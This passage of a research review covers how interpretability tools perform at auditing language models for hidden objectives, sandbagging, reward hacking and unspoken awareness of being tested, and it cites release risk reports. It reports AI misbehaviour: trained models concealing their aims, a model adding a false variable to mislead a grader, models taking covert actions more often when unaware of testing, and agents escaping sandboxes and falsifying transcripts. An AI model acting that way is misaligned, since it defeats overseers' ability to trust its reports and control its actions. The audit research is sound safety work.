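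The strongest feature had a label about cryptographic keys, and its average activation was about 56 times higher on failures. It was active because some of the sentences were about "the keys", but the label could lead a reviewer to think that the model confuses house keys with encryption and loses track of the names. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that phrase and on only 19 of the other 255. The phrase was therefore connected to the failures, but removing the feature didn't fix them, and the model got two of the 45 right instead of three. When the researchers repeated the analysis with five random samples of sentences, the feature ranked first in only one.

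A high rank can also be a poor guide to what a feature does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by its statistical link to the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. The researchers picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, but their tests on four model-SAE pairs are consistent with it.

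Guo and colleagues also used the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, to predict the effect of removing each feature. Among features whose removal had any effect, these predictions gave the right direction 91–97% of the time. Predictions from the statistical link gave the right direction only 17–35% of the time, worse than chance. Reviewers who can steer only a few features should therefore rank them by the effect the gradients predict, where the software allows it.

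### Guarding against misreading during a session

The easiest safeguard is to write down the hypothesis, and what result would count against it, before opening the dashboard. For the invented feature about concealing a mistake, the hypothesis could be that the feature will be more active when the agent hides a failed test than in matched transcripts where it reports one. During the session, the reviewer records how many pages they opened and how many slider positions they tried. Unplanned findings may be worth pursuing, but they need their own tests on new data.

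The reviewer should also set aside some prompts before looking at any activations. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755. A reviewer with 400 transcripts might search 200 and keep the rest for a single final test. Repeating that test with small adjustments makes a chance hit more likely.

The new prompts also need different wording. In the GPT-2 case, a fresh batch from the same templates would have contained "the keys" again, and the misleading feature could have passed. Replacing the phrase with "the spoon" in the same sentences would have shown that the failures depended on the word "keys".

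Shuffling the evidence tests whether a reviewer is using what is on the screen. A colleague prepares ten transcripts, each with a list of active features, and swaps the lists among five of them so that each of the five has the wrong one. The reviewer then picks out those five. Someone guessing would get all five right once in 252 attempts, and at least four right about 10% of the time. A reviewer who can't do better than that isn't learning much about these transcripts from the lists, however convincing each one looked. Reviewers can check a draft report the same way, by asking whether its conclusions would read just as well with another case's evidence attached.

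A second reader helps most when they don't know what the first one concluded. They should see the passages without the label and write their own description of the feature. The passages should include weaker activations, or both readers may make the same mistake. Some disagreement is normal. Even with written criteria, Yoo's two reviewers gave the same score only about half the time, although they were within one point at least 91% of the time. If the two readers describe the feature differently, the report should include both descriptions and the passages that led to each.

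## Whether the tools help auditors find hidden behaviour

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for, but a reviewer checking a new model usually does not. Researchers therefore test auditing tools with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first team knows the behaviour, it can count how often auditors find it with and without a tool.

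### Four human teams and one model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early auditing game at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The model aimed for high scores and concealed this when asked. According to *AuditBench*, a later benchmark built on the same idea, three of the four teams that investigated the model found this objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts.

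SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, describe auditors identifying the objective by inspecting which features were active. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the game does not show how much SAEs contributed. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If exactly one team was going to fail whatever tools it had, there was a one in four chance that it would be the prompt-only team.

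In a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained models to sandbag, or do badly on tests on purpose, and a team of auditors tried to detect them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Introspection Adapters* that the auditors tried ten methods, including prompting, probes that read activations, and further training, and that none reliably identified the sandbagging models.

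### AuditBench: 56 models and an AI investigator

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (February 2026) uses an AI investigator, which lets researchers repeat the game as often as they like. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model had shown it.

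The trained models often revealed their hidden behaviours when asked, so the developers trained them not to. They collected prompts that led to disclosure, had a language model rewrite the replies to remove it, and trained each model on the rewritten replies. For half of the models they used a stricter method called KTO, which also uses the original replies as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of training against disclosure gave 56 models.

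The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under test and, in most settings, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them right. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since a reviewer with ten suspicions still has to work out which one is true. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 for each model under test.

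| Added to ordinary chat | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The model continues a reply whose opening words someone else chose | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | | 34.5–35.0% |
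| Petri transcripts | The investigator reads 50 probing conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The investigator sees a normal reply and one steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tool was useful when paired with the helper, a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results, but it added nothing without it.

All the tools in the table except honesty steering are black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs. *AuditBench* also tested five white-box tools, which read or change the model's internals: two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that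 learned from conversations and had the same milder training, they changed it by less than a point. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 points for conversations. Rank truncation, described earlier, also worked far better on models that learned from documents.

The four groups are equal in size, so the average effect of the five tools across all 56 models was within half a point of zero. This is largely due to honesty steering, which lowered performance by 13 points overall. The other four tools raised performance by about 3 points on average, mostly because of activation oracles and the other kind of steering. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

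The SAE tool was much simpler than a feature dashboard. The developers ran each model on 50 general prompts, recorded the strongest features at one layer, and used a language model to drop tokens whose features had no common theme. The investigator received the resulting list. The test therefore measured how much such a list helps and did not cover the sweeps and matched controls described earlier.

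SAEs did help in one case. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user asked about specific laws. For one of these models, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. If SAEs made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur in about 1 in 130 comparisons, and the researchers chose this example from 56 models. Luck is less likely because the features matched the behaviour. But activation oracles found the same behaviour in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools found it in 15.

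### Why a clue often fails to become an answer

*AuditBench* describes a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool's output contains the answer but the investigator still fails. A run that succeeds through a tool needs three things to go right:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{used}) \times P(\text{clue appears} \mid \text{used}) \times P(\text{right guess} \mid \text{clue appears})$$

Suppose an investigator uses a tool in a third of its runs, the output contains the clue 90% of the time, and the investigator draws the right conclusion from half of those clues. The tool then leads to success in 15% of runs, although it would score 90% on a test of its output alone.

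In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it, though it was a good tool. On models that had learned from documents, a version of the tool with a helper reliably revealed some behaviours that the investigator found in only about 15% of runs with the plain version. The investigator also used prefilling poorly, choosing opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

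Other tools drew the investigator away from methods that were working. When it could read the Petri transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up the false confessions.

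An investigator can have a relevant clue and still miss the hidden behaviour. For a model that hard-coded the answers to tests, the SAE listed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check whether the model's solutions worked. This also happened without white-box tools. Petri's summaries described one model growing more and more enthusiastic, which was the hidden behaviour, but the investigator reported sycophancy.

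User sampling, which has a model write the user's side of a conversation, can give a more useful clue. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and user sampling led it to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

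The developers think the gap may narrow as investigators become more capable. A reviewer using a dashboard has to go through the same three steps, and may also make the misreadings described in the previous section.

### Methods that read the weight difference

Some newer methods avoid part of the gap by producing a plain statement of the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues scaled up the approach described earlier, in which a LoRA adapter makes a modified model explain how it has changed. They trained one of these introspection adapters on nearly 700 models with known behaviours. In their comparison, the investigator succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best method, and 44% with activation oracles, the best white-box tool. But *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the adapter's real lead could be as small as one point.

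Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from Anthropic's first game. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 trained behaviours, but never that the model was trying to score highly with reward models. An auditor would have learned about some of the model's odd habits, but not the aim that connected them.

The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. On a model with no special training, it tends to report behaviours from its own training set. In the UK institute's sandbagging models, 33.0% of the replies described something like sandbagging, but the adapter also falsely attributed it to AuditBench models at a rate of 15.8%. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags, and one reply with the adapter says that it does. The chance rises only to

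$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.330}{0.10 \times 0.330 + 0.90 \times 0.158} \approx 19\%$$

The adapter also works less well on behaviour that the model already had before the adapter was trained. Models reported two AuditBench behaviours in 22% and 26% of replies when the behaviours were introduced after the adapter was trained, and in 8% and 10% when they were already present. Fine-tuning audits avoid this problem, but it matters for tendencies that a model picked up in its original training.

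*LoRAcles* presents a separate language model that receives a LoRA adapter's weights and answers questions about them. According to Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, the software applies SVD to the weight difference and feeds the resulting parts into this model's residual stream. The developers trained it on up to 100,000 LoRA adapters, and it set a new best result on AuditBench. It was also the first tool with any real success at describing backdoor triggers that depend on meaning. But it often makes things up, and it finds only the most prominent changes, which limits its use on models with broader training.

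Boëlle and colleagues' introspection adapter memorised all 520 of its training models within 300 steps, so they made more by averaging the weights of pairs of models, which tends to produce a model with both behaviours. On Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, the share of direct questions that drew out the right behaviour rose by 4.7 points. This was a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 20%. On models trained on documents and then with KTO, the gain was only 0.36 points.

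Some of these low scores may be due more to the models than to the tools. Before their AuditBench experiment, Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the Qwen models. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. If an auditor fails on one of the other six, there may have been little behaviour to find.

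Language models can now look for problems in raw weights without any special training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra identified a small language model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs. It flagged a model poisoned later, through fine-tuning, in only 7 of 10 runs, probably because fine-tuning spreads small changes across all the weights. When the network is simple, an auditor may not need the weights. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator audited small medical prediction networks just by sending them queries. It reported the networks' random noise as faithfully as the faults the researchers had planted, so a person still had to judge which findings mattered.

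### When the model's own explanation can't be trusted

Black-box tools did best on AuditBench partly because a well-chosen prompt could get the models to reveal their hidden behaviour. White-box tools should matter more when a model gives no explanation or a false one. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by controlling what explanation, if any, the model gave of its behaviour.

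Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a situation, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and decides whether to break a safety policy. Its rule might depend on only three of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned only to give the answer, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts.

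An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. A second language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the result matched the model's real answer:

| The auditor sees ten decisions and | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
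| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features and labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking the model worked best. When they were missing or false, gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradients, were the most useful tools. SAE features gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

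Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new case $X$. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ carries about $Y$ beyond what the auditor already has. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help. An apparent benefit in that case comes from asking better questions. A true gain of 5 percentage points needs at least 0.005 nats of information, less than 1% of the 0.69 nats in a coin toss, so even a modest gain in accuracy should be within reach of a tool that reads the right thing.

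The SAE features mostly did not help auditors find hidden behaviour. The researchers scored how strongly each tool pointed to each fact. Whether the fact was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but only 0.1% for an SAE tool that used gradients to pick its features. SAE signals in general were no better than chance at separating facts in the rule from the others. The SAE could show that the model had represented the logging setting, but not whether the setting affected the decision.

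The researchers then had an AI agent try to build a better auditor. The agent ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, including several with SAE features, but improved accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching. The models were small, however, and the hidden rules were simpler than most behaviour a reviewer worries about.

### Whether planted behaviour is too easy to find

The main objection to auditing games is that training a model on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces. Minder and colleagues ran models on 10,000 passages of unrelated text before and after such training. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the change in activations:

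$$\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{after}}_j(x_n) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{before}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is a passage, $N$ is the number of passages and $j$ is the token position. Effects specific to one passage mostly average out, leaving a shift $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j$ that the model applies to any text. When the model had learned false facts about baking, steering it along $\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j$ made it write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

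A GPT-5 agent that was given these activation results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results managed 39%. The first agent still reached 82% without asking any questions, so most of its advantage came from the activation results.

The shift is probably a form of overfitting. Undoing it made the models worse at predicting their training documents, but made two of three kinds of model better at predicting ordinary text. Broad chat training left few or no such traces. White-box tools' success on narrowly trained models may therefore not carry over to a model that developed an unwanted behaviour during normal training.

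This objection makes the poor SAE results on AuditBench more worrying, since the SAEs helped little even with this advantage. The objection also applies to black-box tools. Text completion, which asks a model to continue raw text, works well if the model learned its hidden behaviour from raw text. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, but brought only modest gains on models that had learned it from conversations.

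Researchers can vary how they plant the hidden behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to teach two models of about a billion parameters each three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They adjusted the training until the models in each comparison group showed the habit about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods for one habit often did not hold for another. Activation oracles did worst when the researchers worked the habit into the model's original preference training.

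The researchers also trained new models on the outputs of models that already had the habit. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on the original models, but only 16.3% on the new ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the new models never having seen the artificial training texts, and so not picking up their style. SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

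Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in unrelated text to hide the traces. In their tests, adding a tenth as much unrelated text made the traces much weaker. But in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, with equal amounts of both kinds of text, activation oracles did substantially worse in two, better in two and about the same in four. Mixing therefore doesn't guarantee a harder test. An audit tool's score is weak evidence about a model with an unknown training history unless the tool works across many training methods. Even then, an uncooperative developer can defeat some auditing tools.

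### Models that training has damaged

Planted behaviour can also make a test too hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had made them worse at ordinary conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell from the original model's. When the researchers retrained the models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens also found more in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some of the poor results for white-box tools may therefore come from damaged models, but the evidence is correlational and the researchers did not test whether damage causes the failures.

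Wang and colleagues then built their own models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, with biases that a medical model might pick up. The models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients, or gave Asian patients low doses. To limit the damage, the researchers scaled down the weight difference, as with the slider described earlier. In one age-biased model, the bias stayed at full strength at a setting of 0.8 but became too weak at 0.6 or below.

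The audit covered 163 models that clearly showed a bias. An AI auditor began with ten of a model's biased answers and had 15 turns to work out the pattern. Each use of a white-box tool took two turns. Another language model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5. SAE features, the Jacobian lens and honesty steering all helped the auditor identify the race bias. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered recovery by 0.21. That is a small drop if the figure is in points on the scoring scale, but honesty steering had also hurt results on AuditBench, where it produced false confessions.

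How often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning was a better guide to success. The share of its biased answers that did so correlated at 0.79 with how well the auditor did by prompting alone. This is a reason to read a model's reasoning before opening a dashboard, but it also means that the audits were easiest where a reviewer would need white-box tools least.

In this study, the researchers adapted the SAE tool to the subject by rewriting its feature labels using hospital records. This may partly explain why SAEs did better on the race bias than they did in *AuditBench*, which used general labels.

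### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied surprising replies that models gave to real user prompts, rather than planted behaviour. They edited the prompts to find out what had caused the replies. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program, saying that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The function's misleading input names had caused the error. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 replies when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

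Each experiment produced a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how likely each claim was to be true, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a tool. The tools were labelled SAE features, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles.

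None of the three tools improved the judge's predictions for either of the models tested. The result was the same whether the judge was GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it didn't change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the judge used each tool. Some of the researchers helped develop activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so they had a strong incentive to make the tools work.

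The tools influenced the judge's answers, but the misleading outputs cancelled out the helpful ones. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. Only 0.6% of the natural language autoencoder outputs for true claims stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour. The judge had to guess the connection from the conversation, which it could already read.

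This also explains why the same tools do better on planted behaviour. A model trained to hide a secret word may have that word in its activations during a conversation that never mentions it, so an auditor only has to notice that the word doesn't belong. The function's "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so nothing in the activations stood out.

The test did not allow steering, because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment that the judge is supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviour whose cause someone can find by editing the prompt. Reviewers most need white-box tools when prompt editing cannot reveal the cause, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues see their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, but not as proof that the tools fail there.

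Some researchers defend the tools as sources of ideas to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at the four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested why a model misbehaved or how it worked. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. When Karvonen's team gave Claude Opus a description of each behaviour without its cause, it could guess the cause in all four cases.

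## Using dashboard findings in a release decision

Developers who use tools for inspecting model internals in release reviews mostly use them to find ideas to test by other means. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which used natural language autoencoders (tools that describe activations in words) to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them.

### Explaining behaviour that other tests had found

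Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. It might have been deceiving the user, or it might simply have trusted its own arithmetic.

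Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the autoencoder's descriptions along the transcript, and these suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. They then drew an attribution graph, a kind of circuit graph that Neuronpedia also offers. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and the model relied more on that early answer than on the tool's result.

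The graph is good evidence for the account of where 491 came from. The case against a plan to deceive is weaker, because it depends on what the earlier descriptions didn't mention, and those descriptions leave a lot out.

In the Mythos Preview case, which comes from a training transcript, the model was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model never wrote this in its reasoning. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that the tool "revealed" that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The researchers wrote that the descriptions "suggest" it, which fits the evidence better because nobody can check a claim about a model's thoughts against the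 transcript. A reviewer who relied on the summary would pass on a stronger claim than the researchers made.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Release tests are useful only if a model behaves in them much as it would with real users. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them will look safer than it is. Reviewers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but the model may also suspect one without writing so.

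In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one of the autoencoder's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and generated a description for each. A transcript counted as aware if a language model judged that any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. This judge model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

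The method was applied to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. In ten of them, it flagged the model as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only in the blackmail test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 internal Anthropic coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

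The 5% line is close to the method's own error rate. With 2 flagged sessions in 50, the true rate for ordinary use could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Checking 50 tokens also magnifies small errors. If the method wrongly flags one token in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts that contain no awareness at all. At one wrong flag in 100 tokens, the figure is about 39%.

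The method also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it detected less awareness of being tested than the model had openly stated, partly because the 50 tokens it examined, out of several thousand, rarely came from the relevant sentence. Even the descriptions of tokens beside such a sentence did not mention a test. The researchers therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not as the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

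The researchers checked the measure by changing how test-like the situation was. The audit team had already made steering vectors by subtracting activations on a neutral prompt from activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested. Adding these vectors raised measured awareness in all six evaluations tried, and subtracting them lowered it. This check is partly circular, because it shows only that the autoencoder can detect a direction the researchers added. In a better check, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

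### Whether awareness changes behaviour

To make a release decision, a reviewer needs to know whether the model would behave worse if it did not suspect a test. The clearest steering result in the Opus 4.6 work concerns a related question, whether the model responds to rewards it doesn't mention. A user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

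The researchers edited the autoencoder's descriptions, as they had for the rabbit rhyme, so that even numbers earned a penalty. They then added the resulting vector at one token of the prompt. The model gave odd answers more often than it did with a random vector, and every reply was still a number. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the set-up is far simpler than a realistic safety test.

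OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research examined more directly how awareness of being tested affects misbehaviour, but by editing the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes the 2025 study, which included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models took covert actions more often when the researchers removed mentions of being tested, and less often when they added such mentions. According to The Decoder, Anthropic saw similar behaviour in its own tests of Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

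The effect can also go the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about what a test is looking for, which it calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A reviewer therefore has to measure the effect for each model instead of assuming that models behave better in tests than in real use.

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 2 of 400 test runs, and in 14 of 400 when the reviewer suppresses the direction that represents being tested. Steering with random vectors of the same size gives 3 of 400. The review should report both 0.5% and 3.5%, because the higher rate may be closer to how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. But 3.5% may be too high, because a direction found from prompts about testing could also represent general caution, and suppressing it would then remove caution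 that the model shows to real users. Reviewers can check the 3.5% independently by rewriting the 400 prompts to look more realistic and running them without steering.

The audit team added its vectors at every layer, so the additions accumulated along the residual stream. A random control for this kind of steering has to be added at every layer too, or it will disturb the model less than the vectors it is meant to match.

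Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI describes three ways of measuring alignment: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. All three rely on what a model writes and does. As described earlier, the company's researchers have used SAE features on versions of GPT-4o, but their aim was to study how misalignment arises.

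Outside companies are building internal monitors that could be used on such models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models' activations show a clear signal when the models exploit flaws in a task to earn a reward, and that probes can detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's plan to work on practical safety problems and measure its progress by experiment. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence.

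### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's risk reports combine its evidence about dangerous behaviour. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised this to "low". Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

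Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. The company's four reasons for this claim are its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Audits like the one of Opus 4.6 are part of the alignment assessment. Internal tools therefore support one of four reasons for one of eight claims, and the conclusion could hold without them. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

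In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic updated the argument for its November models. Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert abilities, which weakened the reason based on the alignment assessment, but Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the other reasons sufficient. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but he worries that a series of small updates could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being convincing.

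METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, though METR wanted more analysis in places. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) was harsher. METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

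If the main reason for reassurance is that models are not yet capable enough to do great harm, that reason gets weaker with each release, and developers will need better evidence, including internal evidence, that their models are not misaligned.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also explains that more reliable tools are urgently needed because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes is therefore becoming less informative before the internal tools are ready to replace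 it.

### What access outside evaluators get

An evaluator can check internal evidence only if the developer lets them run the tools. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access.

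In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

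Goodfire's assignment is the closest to feature inspection. It will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor training runs. Apollo will have six people there for four months and will test, among other claims, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. If models reason without writing it down, detecting that reasoning will depend partly on tools that inspect model internals.

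The terms of a review can limit what a published finding includes. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this affects its conclusions.

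Investigators' access after an incident can be much narrower. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words.

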